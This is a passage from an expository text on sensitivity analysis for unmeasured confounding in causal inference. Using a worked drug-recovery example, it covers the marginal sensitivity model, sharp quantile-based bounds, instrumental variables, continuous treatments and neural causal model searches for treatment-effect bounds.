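The no-assumption interval for the drug table, [−0.30, 0.70], allows for hidden factors that completely determine who takes the drug, as they do in the two models that reach its endpoints. Most real hidden factors are weaker. For example, good general health may make patients more likely to take a drug, but some healthy patients will still go without it. A *sensitivity model* limits the strength of the hidden confounding with a number the analyst chooses, called the *sensitivity parameter*. The strictest limit allows no hidden confounding and gives a single value for the effect, while removing the limit gives the no-assumption bounds again.

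### A limit on the odds of treatment

Zhiqiang Tan proposed the most widely used version, the *marginal sensitivity model*, in 2006. It uses odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability. Let e(w) be the probability of treatment among people with measured covariates w, and e(w,u) the probability among those who also have the value u of the hidden factors. The model requires that, for every w and u,

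1/Λ ≤ [e(w,u) / (1 − e(w,u))] / [e(w) / (1 − e(w))] ≤ Λ

and that W and U together account for all the confounding. In words, learning a person's hidden factors can multiply or divide their odds of treatment by at most Λ. If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

The drug table has no covariates, and the overall odds of taking the drug are 0.40/0.60 = 2/3. With Λ = 2, the odds for any value of U must lie between 1/3 and 4/3, so the probability of taking the drug lies between 0.25 and 0.57. This rules out the model from the first section in which healthier people choose a useless drug. In that model, unhealthy patients take the drug with probability 0.20, so their odds are 0.25. The overall odds are 8/3 times as large, which exceeds the limit of 2.

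The range of treatment probabilities that a given Λ allows depends on how common the treatment is. Qi and Xiong calculate that a Λ of 2 allows probabilities from 0.14 to 0.40 if a quarter of people are treated, and from 0.60 to 0.86 if three quarters are.

Λ does not limit how strongly U affects the outcome. U can include any number of factors, and it may determine recovery completely.

### Reweighting the treated patients

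To find the recovery rate if everyone took the drug, we again need the rate at which the 600 untreated patients would have recovered with it. Let r(u) be how many times as common the value u is among untreated patients as among treated ones:

r(u) = P(U=u | X=0) / P(U=u | X=1)

By Bayes' rule, r(u) equals the overall odds of treatment divided by the odds given u, so it lies between 1/Λ and Λ. Patients with the same u would respond to the drug in the same way on average, whether or not they took it. We can therefore get the missing rate by reweighting the treated patients so that their hidden factors match those of the untreated:

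P(Y_1=1 | X=0) = E[ r(U)·Y | X=1 ]

The weights must average 1 among the treated, because the probabilities of all values of U among the untreated add up to 1.

Of the treated patients, 75% recovered. If r₁ is the average weight of those who recovered and r₀ the average weight of those who did not, then

0.75·r₁ + 0.25·r₀ = 1

and the missing rate is 0.75·r₁. With Λ = 2, the largest missing rate comes from setting r₀ to 1/2, which makes r₁ = 7/6 and the rate 0.875. The smallest comes from setting r₀ to 2, which makes r₁ = 2/3 and the rate 0.50. So P(Y_1=1) lies between 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.600 and 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.875 = 0.825.

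The same calculation for going without the drug gives [0.267, 0.467]. Subtracting gives an ATE between 0.133 and 0.558. Other values of Λ give:

| Λ | P(Y_1=1) | P(Y_0=1) | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 1.5 | [0.675, 0.800] | [0.289, 0.400] | [0.275, 0.511] |
| 2 | [0.600, 0.825] | [0.267, 0.467] | [0.133, 0.558] |
| 8/3 | [0.500, 0.844] | [0.250, 0.500] | [0, 0.594] |
| 5 | [0.390, 0.870] | [0.227, 0.547] | [−0.157, 0.643] |
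| no limit | [0.300, 0.900] | [0.200, 0.600] | [−0.300, 0.700] |

Subtracting is sharp here because a single model reaches both extremes. In the model for the lower end at Λ = 2, 46.7% of patients recover with or without the drug, and they take it with probability 4/7. Another 13.3% recover only with the drug, and the remaining 40% never recover. Both of these groups take the drug with probability 1/4. This model reproduces all four cells of the table, stays within Λ = 2 and has an ATE of 0.133. Dorn and Guo (2021) proved in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that such a model always exists for the ATE under Tan's assumption.

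The lower end reaches zero at Λ = 8/3, and the model with the useless drug attains it. Confounding with a smaller Λ could not explain away the whole effect.

### Why rescaling the weights is not enough

Before Dorn and Guo, the standard method came from Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2019). It starts from inverse propensity weighting, in which each treated patient stands for 1/e(w,u) people. At Λ = 2, a treated patient in the drug table can stand for 1.75 to 4 people. The method searches over all weights in this range and divides by their total, so the result is always an average.

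To get a high recovery rate, the search gives weight 4 to the 300 treated patients who recovered and 1.75 to the 100 who did not, for a rate of 1,200/1,375 = 0.873. But these weights make the 400 treated patients stand for 1,375 people, and the table has only 1,000. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1,000 violates the limit on confounding, because each patient who did not recover then stands for only 1.27 people, which implies odds of treatment 5.5 times the overall odds.

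The interval for P(Y_1=1) is therefore [0.568, 0.873], which is valid but wider than the sharp interval, [0.600, 0.825]. For the ATE, rescaled weights give [0.101, 0.651], and the lower end reaches zero at about Λ = 2.45 instead of the correct 2.67. A reader would conclude that the finding is more sensitive to hidden confounding than it is.

Covariates can make the problem much worse, because the weights must average out correctly at every covariate value. In one of Dorn and Guo's examples, a coin flip decides treatment regardless of a covariate W. The older method still allows a model in which people with low W have a one-third chance of treatment and people with high W have a two-thirds chance, which the data contradict. At Λ = 2, the sharp interval for the mean treated outcome is [−0.27, 0.27]. The older interval widens without limit as the spread of W grows, and is at least [−0.85, 0.85]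 when W has a standard deviation of 3.

### The quantile rule

Getting the average right at every covariate value looks like infinitely many constraints. Dorn and Guo showed that the solution has a simple form. To make the missing mean as large as possible, sort the treated people with the same covariates by outcome. Give weight Λ to those above the quantile

τ = Λ/(Λ + 1)

and weight 1/Λ to those below it. The weights then average exactly 1. To make the mean as small as possible, give weight Λ to outcomes below the quantile 1 − τ and 1/Λ to the rest.

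The cutoff at Λ = 2 is the two-thirds quantile. Suppose the lowest-paid third of graduates earn $20 an hour on average, the middle third $28 and the top third $42. The average for all graduates is $30. For non-graduates, had they graduated, the highest possible average is

(2 × 42 + ½ × 28 + ½ × 20) / 3 = $36

and the lowest is (2 × 20 + ½ × 28 + ½ × 42)/3 = $25. If 40% of workers have degrees, the average wage if everyone had one lies between $27.00 and $33.60. No cap on wages was necessary, although the no-assumption bounds needed one. The limit on r does the same job, because a wage that no graduate earns can't become common among non-graduates who get a degree.

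For the drug, 300 of the 400 treated patients recovered and 100 did not. We give weight ½ to the lowest two thirds and weight 2 to the top third, so the cutoff falls among the patients who recovered. Their total weight is 350 out of 400, or 0.875, as we found earlier.

If outcomes follow a bell curve around their predicted values, with the same spread in both treatment groups at each covariate value, Dorn and Guo's bounds on the ATE become

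estimate without hidden confounding ± (Λ − 1/Λ) · φ(z_τ) · σ

Here σ is the average standard deviation of the outcome among people with the same covariates and treatment, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and z_τ is its τ quantile. At Λ = 2 the margin is 0.55σ, so hidden confounding of that strength could account for all of an estimated effect of 0.5σ, but not one of σ. Measuring covariates that predict the outcome well reduces σ and so narrows this interval, but it doesn't narrow the no-assumption interval for a yes-or-no outcome.

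### Confounding as a shift in the hidden factors

*Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) describes confounding as a difference between two populations. In the useless-drug model, 75% of the patients who took the drug are healthy. If everyone took it, 50% would be healthy, the share in the whole population. Patients with the same health respond to the drug the same way in both cases, so the recovery rates differ only because the distribution of U has shifted.

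Their *generalised marginal sensitivity model* limits this shift directly:

s⁻ ≤ P(U=u | X=x, w) / P(U=u | do(X=x), w) ≤ s⁺

In the example, the ratio is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 for healthy patients and 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 for unhealthy ones. The limits can depend on the treatment and the covariates. A convenient choice uses a sensitivity parameter Γ and a weight q between 0 and 1:

1/s⁺ = q + (1 − q)/Γ, 1/s⁻ = q + (1 − q)·Γ

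Tan's model is the case where Γ = Λ and q is the probability of receiving x. That share of the population already receives x, so only the hidden factors of the remaining share, 1 − q, can cause a shift. Setting q = 0 gives a model for continuous treatments such as doses, and setting q = 1 rules out hidden confounding.

An analyst can also raise q for particular groups. If the hidden factor is a gene known not to matter at certain ages, setting q = 1 for people of those ages narrows the interval without changing Γ for anyone else. In a simulation with a continuous treatment and no hidden confounding in one part of the population, this reduced the average width at Γ = 2 from 1.25 to 0.63. For discrete treatments, the bounds are sharp if q is at least the probability of receiving x.

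The generalisation also covers several treatments at once, quantiles of the outcome, and effects that pass through a mediator. Frauen and colleagues use it to estimate how much bans on gatherings of more than five people during the COVID-19 pandemic reduced case growth other than by reducing people's movements. The bounds show a reduction for every Γ below 6, where Γ limits the hidden confounding between the bans and movement. Values near 6 allow strong confounding of this kind, but the analysis assumes that no hidden factor affects both movement and case growth. Fear of the virus might well affect both, since frightened people stay at home and take more care when they go out.

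### What other sensitivity parameters limit

Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 model predates Tan's and suits studies that match each treated person with a similar untreated one. Its parameter Γ limits the ratio of treatment odds between any two people with the same covariates, whereas Λ compares each person with the average. In the useless-drug model, the odds are 1.5 for healthy patients and 0.25 for unhealthy ones, so Γ is 6, while Λ is 8/3. *A Neural Framework for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows that Rosenbaum's model also amounts to a limit on the shift in U.

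Rosenbaum's assumption is stronger than Tan's when Γ and Λ are the same number. A study that satisfies Rosenbaum's limit with Γ = 2 also satisfies Tan's with Λ = 2, but satisfying Tan's with Λ = 2 only guarantees Rosenbaum's with Γ = 4. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug lies in [0.66, 0.81] with Γ = 2, compared with [0.60, 0.825] with Λ = 2.

Subtracting is also less reliable in Rosenbaum's model. At Γ = 2, the lowest treated rate minus the highest untreated rate is 0.26. The treated rate is lowest only if everyone who would recover with the drug has the higher odds of taking it and everyone else has the lower odds. The untreated rate is highest only if everyone who would recover without the drug has the higher odds and everyone else has the lower odds. A patient whom the drug helps would need both the higher and the lower odds, so the two extremes can occur together only if the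 drug helps nobody. In that case, the ATE could not be 0.26.

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett (2020) limit the hidden factor's links with both the treatment and the outcome, in a linear regression. Let a be the share of the variation in treatment, after adjusting for covariates, that U explains. Let b be the share of the variation in the outcome that U explains after adjusting for covariates and treatment. If treatment explains a share R of the variation in the outcome after adjustment, then U can reduce the estimated effect to zero if

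b · a/(1 − a) ≥ R/(1 − R)

For the drug, R is 1/6 and the right-hand side is 0.2. The *robustness value* is the solution with a = b, which is 0.36 here. A hidden factor could not remove the effect if it explained less than 36% of both the variation in who takes the drug and the remaining variation in recovery. In the useless-drug model, health explains only 17% of the first but all of the second. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) reports a robustness value of 0.83 in a worked example with a much stronger effect.

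Limiting b is an advantage if the analyst knows that no single factor predicts the outcome well, since Tan's model always allows for a factor that predicts it perfectly. However, the result concerns a regression coefficient, which may differ from the ATE if the effect varies between people.

Peña (2022), in *Simple yet sharp sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, limits only the probability of the outcome. The analyst specifies its highest and lowest values, M and m, across all values of the treatment and the hidden factors. The interval always includes zero effect, because the hidden factors could still determine who gets treated. For the drug, the narrowest interval this method can give is [0, 0.42]. In data on smoking and death, the observed risk ratio was 1.28, and the interval for the true ratio ranged from [1.00, 1.28] at its narrowest to [0.12, 14.9] with no limits on M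 and m.

| Sensitivity model | What the analyst limits | Values in the useless-drug model |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Odds of treatment given U, relative to the overall odds | Λ = 8/3 |
| Rosenbaum | Odds of treatment for any two people, relative to each other | Γ = 6 |
| Cinelli and Hazlett | Shares of variation in treatment and outcome that U explains | 17% and 100% |
| Peña | Highest and lowest probability of the outcome | M = 1, m = 0 |

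Tan's and Rosenbaum's parameters must both cover the most extreme case, however rare. If one patient in 10,000 has a hidden condition that makes the drug compulsory, no finite Λ is large enough. Yao Zhang and Qingyuan Zhao (2026) instead limit an average of the squared departures. Their bounds can be narrower, but *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* gives an example where they are wider. When both parameters are set to the smallest values the same true model allows, Tan's limit gives an ATE in [−0.100, 0.100] and the limit on the average gives [−0.118, 0.118].

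Another option is to limit how many people are confounded. In *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026), the analyst chooses a share θ of the population in which the confounding can take any form, and assumes there is none in the rest. If θ is 20%, the paper's formulas give bounds of [0.60, 0.90] on the recovery rate with the drug. The lower bound is the same as for Λ = 2, but the upper bound is no better than with no assumptions.

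### Choosing Λ

Analysts can't learn Λ from the data, because the table is as consistent with Λ = 1 as with Λ = 5. They often use the strength of the measured covariates as a benchmark instead. They leave one covariate out, re-estimate everyone's odds of treatment, and record the largest change, then repeat this for each covariate.

Dorn and Guo applied sharp bounds to data on union membership and wages among 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. After adjustment for eight covariates, union members earned about 26% more than non-members (0.23 in log wages, with a 90% confidence interval of [0.18, 0.27]). Economists have long suspected that part of this gap reflects skill, because skilled workers may be more likely to get union jobs and would earn more anyway. At Λ = 2, the confidence interval from the sharp bounds still excluded zero, but the interval from the older method included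 it.

Leaving out whether a worker was black changed the odds of union membership by a factor of at most 1.4, and leaving out whether he was a labourer changed them by at most 1.9. Only leaving out whether he lived in the South changed any worker's odds by a factor of 2 or more. Dorn and Guo conclude that the finding is fairly robust to confounding by skill. This is reasonable if skill matters less than region for getting a union job, but we can't tell from the benchmarks whether it does.

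The result of a study of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a catheter into the heart to monitor it, was much less robust to hidden confounding. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the sharp bounds to survival times and applied them to 5,735 critically ill patients. Patients who had the procedure were less likely to survive 30 days, even after adjustment. But the interval for the effect includes zero once Λ reaches about 1.2, or 1.15 with the older bounds. The benchmarks ranged from 1.07 to 35.6, with a median of 1.63, so a hidden factor weaker than the typical measured one could explain the result. The 35.6 is somewhat suspect because each benchmark is the largest change for any patient, so a single unusual patient can determine it.

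Expert opinion may not settle the matter either. Baitairian and colleagues also analysed 686 breast cancer patients, some of whom received tamoxifen in addition to chemotherapy. An expert thought any hidden confounding was probably weaker than the confounding due to tumour size, whose benchmark was about 2.05. But the apparent benefit at five years disappears at a Λ of 1.47 or 1.58, depending on the estimator, so hidden confounding could be weaker than that due to tumour size and still explain the apparent benefit.

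Benchmarks have sampling error too. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) examines whether losing a sibling lowers a child's educational attainment. The hidden factor is whether the sibling who died was disabled, and the benchmark is whether the mother gave birth as a teenager. Even if we assume that the hidden factor affects education no more than the benchmark does, the comparison is inconclusive. The confidence interval for the teenage-birth coefficient extends to −0.383, while the one for the sibling's death comes as close to zero as −0.344. If both coefficients are at these limits, a hidden factor as strong as the benchmark could account for the whole association.

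The deeper objection is that hidden factors need not resemble measured ones. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) points out that benchmarks imply no limit on the hidden confounding unless we assume that the hidden and measured factors are in some sense exchangeable. That assumption is often doubtful. Researchers try to measure the most important factors, which suggests that the ones they miss are weaker. But some factors go unmeasured because they are hard to record, such as a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks, and these may be the reason for the treatment.

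Many analysts therefore report the *tipping value*, the smallest Λ at which the interval includes zero, and leave readers to judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. The tipping value for the drug is 8/3. Analysts who report it don't have to choose a Λ in advance, but readers often have only the benchmarks to judge by. A tipping value also does not measure how likely an effect of zero is. In the drug table at Λ = 8/3, the possible effects range from zero to 0.594.

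### Using an instrument to test and tighten the limit

An instrument can provide evidence about Λ. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* applies Tan's limit separately within each group that a lottery creates. In its invented trial, 30% of the control group and 70% of the treatment group take the treatment. Among those who take it, 45% have the outcome in the control group and 60% in the treatment group. Without hidden confounding within the groups (Λ = 1), these would also be the groups' outcome rates if everyone took the treatment. But a lottery creates groups in which those rates are equal, so Λ can't be 1 and must be at least 1.375.

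The lottery also narrows the interval, because only values that both groups allow can be right. At Λ = 1.6 the bounds on the ATE are:

| Assumptions | ATE |
|---|---|
| Instrument only | [−0.118, 0.482] |
| Limit on confounding within each group only | [−0.047, 0.321] |
| Both | [0.131, 0.293] |

The last interval is much narrower than the overlap of the other two. Running the two analyses separately and intersecting their intervals would give a range that includes zero.

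The paper applies this to data from the Oregon health insurance lottery, which gave some low-income adults the chance to enrol in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme. It examines whether coverage makes people more likely to visit an emergency department. Among 22,170 adults, an analysis that assumes no hidden confounding estimates an increase of 15.8 percentage points. The lottery data reject that assumption (p = 0.03) but do not reject Λ = 1.1 or 1.2.

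With the instrument, the 95% confidence band excludes zero up to about Λ = 1.60, where it runs from almost exactly zero to 27 percentage points. Without the instrument, the band starts to include zero at Λ = 1.49 using a sharp method and at 1.38 using another. The instrument alone gives a confidence interval from −24.7 to 52.4 points, so the evidence that coverage increases emergency visits across the whole population depends on accepting some limit on the confounding. The gain from adding the instrument also depends on the instrument being valid. If winning the lottery changed how people sought care other than through coverage, both the tighter interval and the test of Λ could be wrong.

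## Continuous treatments and searches with neural networks

When a treatment has many levels, such as the dose of a drug, the list of response types becomes too long to use. With doses from 0 to 100 mg in whole milligrams and a yes-or-no outcome, a patient could respond in 2¹⁰¹ ways, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. With a continuous dose, each patient's response is a curve, and there are infinitely many possible curves. The no-assumption formula is also little use with a continuous dose. Almost nobody receives exactly 37.2 mg, so the formula gives an interval close to [0, 1] for the recovery rate at that dose.

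To get a useful interval, we have to limit how fast some quantity in the model can change with the dose. Some researchers derive formulas for the bounds from such limits, and others use neural networks to search, among models that fit the data, for those with the smallest and largest effects.

### Identical data, opposite advice

*Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) gives two models that produce the same data. In both, a hidden factor U follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each person's treatment is X = −U/2.

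| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Y = −X² + U² | Y = X² + U²/2 |
| Outcome among people who received x | 3x² | 3x² |
| Mean outcome if everyone received x | 1 − x² | 1/2 + x² |

The observed outcomes agree because U² = 4X², so both formulas reduce to Y = 3X². If we set everyone's treatment to x, the average of U² stays at 1, which gives the last row. If higher outcomes are better, x = 0 is the best treatment in Model A and the worst in Model B.

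Many other models fit the data equally well. For any number c, the formula Y = cX² + (3 − c)U²/4 also reduces to Y = 3X². Model A has c = −1, Model B has c = 1, and with c = 0 the treatment does nothing. Moving everyone from x = 0 to x = 1 changes the mean outcome by exactly c, so the effect could be any number. Every one of these models has a smooth response curve, so assuming smoothness isn't enough, and we need a numerical limit on how steep the curve can be.

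### Two limits on steepness

Let g(x, x′) be the mean outcome that people who received x′ would have had if they had received x instead. Averaging g(x, x′) over the treatments x′ that people received gives the mean outcome if everyone received x. We observe g only on the diagonal, where x′ = x, because g(x, x) is μ(x), the mean outcome among people who received x.

Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed two conditions that link the unknown values to the diagonal:

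- *Smooth treatment response*: if we change the treatment of a fixed group by one unit, its mean outcome changes by at most b.
- *Smooth treatment selection*: if we give two groups the same treatment, and they had originally received treatments one unit apart, their mean outcomes differ by at most a.

The selection condition limits the confounding. Without confounding, all groups would have the same mean outcome under the same treatment, and *a* would be 0.

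Zhang derives the selection condition, which Kim and colleagues assumed directly, from a limit on how the hidden factors affect treatment. Among people with the same hidden factors, the density of doses may change only so quickly from one dose to the next. For example, suppose doses in the whole population are spread evenly over an interval of length 2, giving a density of 0.5, and outcomes also have a range of 2. If the density among people with the same hidden factors changes by at most 0.05 per unit of dose, then a is 0.05 × 2/0.5 = 0.2. At doses that fewer people receive, the density is lower, so the permitted difference between groups is larger.

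### The cheapest route to a known value

To bound an unknown g(x, x′), we can start from any known value μ(s) and pay for each change. Changing the treatment from s to x costs b per unit, and changing the group from s to x′ costs a per unit. Every starting point gives a valid upper limit, so we take the lowest:

upper limit on g(x, x′) = min over s of { μ(s) + b·|x − s| + a·|x′ − s| }

For the lower limit, we subtract the penalties and take the highest result. We then replace any limit that falls outside the possible range of outcomes with the nearest possible value, and average over the treatments people received.

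In Zhang's smallest example, equal numbers of people receive doses 0, 1 and 2, and the groups' average outcomes are 0, −1 and 0. Both a and b are 1. The query is the mean outcome if everyone received dose 2.

| Dose received | Start from dose 0 | Start from dose 1 | Start from dose 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The people who received dose 1 averaged −1. At that dose, the people who received dose 0 would average at most 1 higher, which is 0. Raising their dose from 1 to 2 adds at most 1, so they would average at most 1 at dose 2. Starting from either of the other doses gives a weaker limit of 2. Averaging the last column gives an upper bound of 1/3.

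Kim and colleagues' combined bound uses only two starting points for each group, the dose the group received and the dose in the query. For the dose-0 group these are 0 and 2, which both give 2, so the combined upper bound is 2/3. The lower bound is −1 either way.

Their combined bound, which they had presented as sharp, can be too loose when the observed averages dip at intermediate doses, as they do here. Their proof builds a model in which the average outcome is the same at every dose, where no intermediate starting point can improve the bound.

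The bound of 1/3 is sharp because some compatible model reaches it. Let the hidden factor be the dose a person chooses, and give each group these mean outcomes:

| Group | At dose 0 | At dose 1 | At dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose dose 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chose dose 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Chose dose 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring entries never differ by more than 1, so both conditions hold, and the diagonal matches the data. Zhang proves that the same construction works in general. The upper limits always form a compatible model, and so do the lower limits. Mixing the two models gives every value in between. The result also holds for doses that nobody received.

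Subtracting the bounds at two doses does not give sharp bounds on the effect of changing the dose. In the example, the mean outcome lies in [−1, 1/3] at dose 2 and in [−1, −1/3] at dose 1, so subtraction gives [−2/3, 4/3] for the effect of raising everyone's dose from 1 to 2. But under the response condition, no group's mean can change by more than 1. Applying this cap to each group before averaging gives the sharp interval, [−1/3, 1]. The response condition alone gives [−1, 1], whatever the data are. To get informative bounds on such effects, Kim and colleagues had to add a monotonicity assumption.

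### Limiting the density of the treatment

Tan's marginal sensitivity model limits the odds of treatment, which are not defined for a continuous dose. Jesson and colleagues adapted it in 2022 by limiting a ratio of densities instead:

1/Λ ≤ p(x | w, u) / p(x | w) ≤ Λ

With Λ = 2, a person's hidden factors can at most double or halve the density of any dose. This is the continuous case of the generalised model that Frauen and colleagues describe as a shift in the hidden factors.

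The quantile rule from the previous section gives the bounds for continuous treatments. In the wage example, the rule bounded only the average for people without a degree. Here it bounds the average for the whole population, because almost nobody receives any one exact dose.

This method uses only the outcomes of people at the dose in question, so it needs no limit on how steep the response is, but it gives no information about doses that nobody took. It also excludes models in which the hidden factors determine the dose exactly, such as Models A and B, however large Λ is.

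A formula is not available for every combination of query and sensitivity model, so Frauen and colleagues use a two-stage neural framework to cover more of them. The first stage fits a network to the observed outcomes. The second keeps the outcome mechanism fixed and shifts the distribution of the hidden factors, within the limits of the sensitivity model, to make the query as large or as small as possible. The framework handles Rosenbaum's model with continuous doses, and queries about several outcomes at once, such as the probability that blood pressure and heart rate both stay below a danger level.

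### How the intervals compare

Zhang tested the bounds on invented models with known effects. Another set of models used data from the International Stroke Trial, with blood pressure as the treatment, death within six months as the outcome, and the patient's level of consciousness as the hidden factor. The causal effects in these models are constructed, so they aren't evidence of how blood pressure affects real patients. The table shows the average width of the interval as a share of the outcome's range.

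| Test | Zhang | Kim and colleagues | Density limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 models with 5, 7 or 9 doses | 0.112 | 0.138 | 0.048 |
| 500 models with continuous doses | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| Stroke trial, 75 queries | 0.0373 | 0.0378 | 0.0756 |

All the intervals contained the true means. Zhang's were about 19% narrower than Kim and colleagues' for the invented models, but only 1.3% narrower for the stroke data. The invented models suit the new method because their responses are V-shaped or nearly so, and the extra starting points help most when the lowest outcome is at an intermediate dose. In four other families of smooth curves, the reduction in width was 1% to 6%. The reduction disappeared when the hidden factor strongly influenced the dose.

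The comparison with the density limit is less informative, because Zhang chose the smallest Λ whose intervals contained the true answers. The smoothness methods were also run with the true values of their constants. An analyst with real data would know neither the true answers nor these constants.

### Choosing the constants

The data put a lower limit on a + b. The observed average μ(x) changes with x both because the treatment changes and because the group changes, so under both conditions its slope is at most a + b. If the observed slope is larger, no model satisfies both conditions. But the slope doesn't determine how to divide the total between a and b, or whether the true total is larger than this lower limit.

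The choice of a and b can matter a great deal, as Models A and B show. For treatments between −2 and 2, the observed curve 3x² has a slope of at most 12. In Model A, people who received x′ would have a mean of 4x′² − x² under x, which requires b = 4 and a = 16. In Model B, the mean is 2x′² + x², which requires b = 4 and a = 8. Zhang works through Model A with b = 4 and a = 8. These values add up to 12, so the data do not contradict them, but a = 8 rules out Model A itself.

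Subject knowledge can help the analyst choose b, since laboratory studies may show how steeply a response can rise with dose. A value for a is harder to justify because it depends on hidden differences between people who chose different doses. As with Λ, the analyst can report the interval for several values and show where the conclusion changes.

### Searching with generative models

Zhang's formula applies to one treatment and one outcome, with or without measured covariates. For more complicated diagrams with continuous variables, researchers usually search for the extreme models numerically.

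A *neural causal model* is a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks. For the diagram X → Y, X ↔ Y, the program draws random values for U. One network computes the treatment from U, and another computes the outcome from the treatment and the same U. An intervention replaces the output of the treatment network with the chosen value. Training adjusts the networks to make the query as large as possible while the simulated data match the real data, and then repeats this to make the query as small as possible.

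Xia and colleagues introduced these models in 2021 for discrete variables. In the same year, Hu and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to tell simulated data from real data. In 2022, Balazadeh and colleagues used a more stable measure of fit and applied the method to continuous treatments.

Padh, Zeitler and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Causal Programming for Bounding Treatment Effects*, use neural networks for only part of the model. The analyst first chooses a few basis curves, such as 1, x and x². Each person's response is a weighted sum of these curves, and neural networks determine how the weights vary with the hidden factors. With an instrument Z, the program fits the relation between Z and X once and keeps it fixed. It then searches for the smallest and largest effects among models that match the means of Y and Y² for each combination of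 X and Z. The choice of curves is a causal assumption. Padh and colleagues point out that even with a valid instrument, the effect of a continuous treatment has no informative bounds unless we restrict how the treatment and outcome can depend on the hidden factors.

### Pulling on the query

A search can treat the data as a constraint, and find the largest query among models whose misfit D is below some tolerance. It can also combine the two aims in a penalised objective:

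minimise D(M) − λ·Q(M)

Here D(M) measures how far the model's distribution is from the data, and Q(M) is the value of the query under the model. A positive λ favors models with higher values of the query, and a negative λ favors models with lower values.

In the drug table, the sharp upper bound on the ATE is 0.70, the sum of two cells. For a model to exceed this bound by δ, its values for those two cells must add up to 0.70 + δ. Let D be the sum of the squared errors in the four cells. The smallest D comes from raising each of the two cells by δ/2 and lowering each of the others by δ/2, which gives D = δ². Minimising δ² − λδ gives δ = λ/2, so the pull takes the model past the sharp bound by λ/2.

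| λ | ATE found | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.0001 |
| approaching 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

So the penalised search overshoots the sharp bound. A smaller λ reduces the overshoot, but training becomes difficult when the misfit has to be extremely small. *Estimating Causal Bounds From Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (Zhu, Amruth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by solving the problem at several moderate values of λ and extrapolating the query linearly to λ = 0. The paper shows that, under regularity conditions, the query changes in proportion to λ and the misfit in proportion to λ², as in the table. If the results depart from this pattern, λ is too large for the extrapolation.

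Their method improves on the earlier searches when the observed variables are discrete. It computes every cell's probability exactly, so it needs neither adversarial training nor simulated categories. They tested it on three diagrams with instruments, where exact bounds are available, and its bounds were consistently closer to the exact ones than those of earlier general neural methods. The treatment and outcome must be discrete, though the hidden factors can be continuous.

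### What the consistency results guarantee

*Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment* (Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives the main theoretical result for continuous variables. It shows that neural causal models can approximate any structural causal model with bounded variables, functions of limited steepness and hidden factors that have a reasonably regular distribution. The approximation covers both the observed data and the results of interventions.

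A close fit to the data does not guarantee an accurate ATE. They construct a case in which the true ATE is point identified, yet some models match the data as closely as we like and still have an ATE that is wrong by more than a fixed amount. This is possible because these models are extremely steep, so the search must limit the steepness of the networks.

With that limit, they prove a form of consistency. If the networks become larger and the tolerance for misfit shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows, the estimated lower end settles into a range between the true effect and a lower bound that is slightly too loose. The bound is loose because the networks need to be steeper than the true functions to approximate them. The theorem allows them to be steeper by a factor of √(inputs × outputs), which is 2 for a function with four inputs and one output.

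In the limit, the interval contains the true effect, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it equals the sharp interval. The proof also assumes that the search finds the best model in the permitted class, but training a neural network may not find it.

Zhang, Chen and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Gaussian Processes for Robust Treatment Effect Evaluation with Unobserved Confounding*, return to something like response types by dividing the values of the hidden factors into finitely many cells and treating everyone in a cell as responding alike. With enough cells, such a model can approximate the data and the average effects of any model with a continuous treatment and hidden confounding. They then use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves, to compute how plausible each effect is given the data. However, their models can approximate every value of c in the formula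 from the start of this section. These values all fit the data equally well, so the plausibility of each depends on the prior. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* also reports a distribution over answers, from a network trained in advance on many discrete models.

### Errors that narrow the interval and errors that widen it

| Problem | Effect on the interval |
|---|---|
| The search stops at a local optimum | Too narrow |
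| The networks or basis curves can't represent the extreme models | Too narrow |
| The networks can be steeper than the true functions | Too wide |
| The fit to the data is loose | Too wide |

Neural searches can get stuck at local optima, as can the simpler searches described earlier. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) notes that Padh and colleagues acknowledged this risk, although they reported no consistent evidence that their search got stuck. Even a perfect search would miss models that the networks or basis curves can't represent. For example, if the true response has a threshold and the basis contains only straight lines, the interval may exclude the true effect.

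A loose fit is safer, because it adds models without removing any. In the drug table, allowing a misfit of 0.0025 would raise the upper bound from 0.70 to 0.75. But the extra width can hide a real conclusion, as it did when Tan and colleagues compared their method with autobounds, the branch-and-bound program, on samples of 5,000:

| Problem | Neural search | Autobounds | Sharp bounds | True effect |
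|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument, all variables binary | [−0.49, 0.05] | [−0.45, −0.05] | [−0.45, −0.04] | −0.31 |
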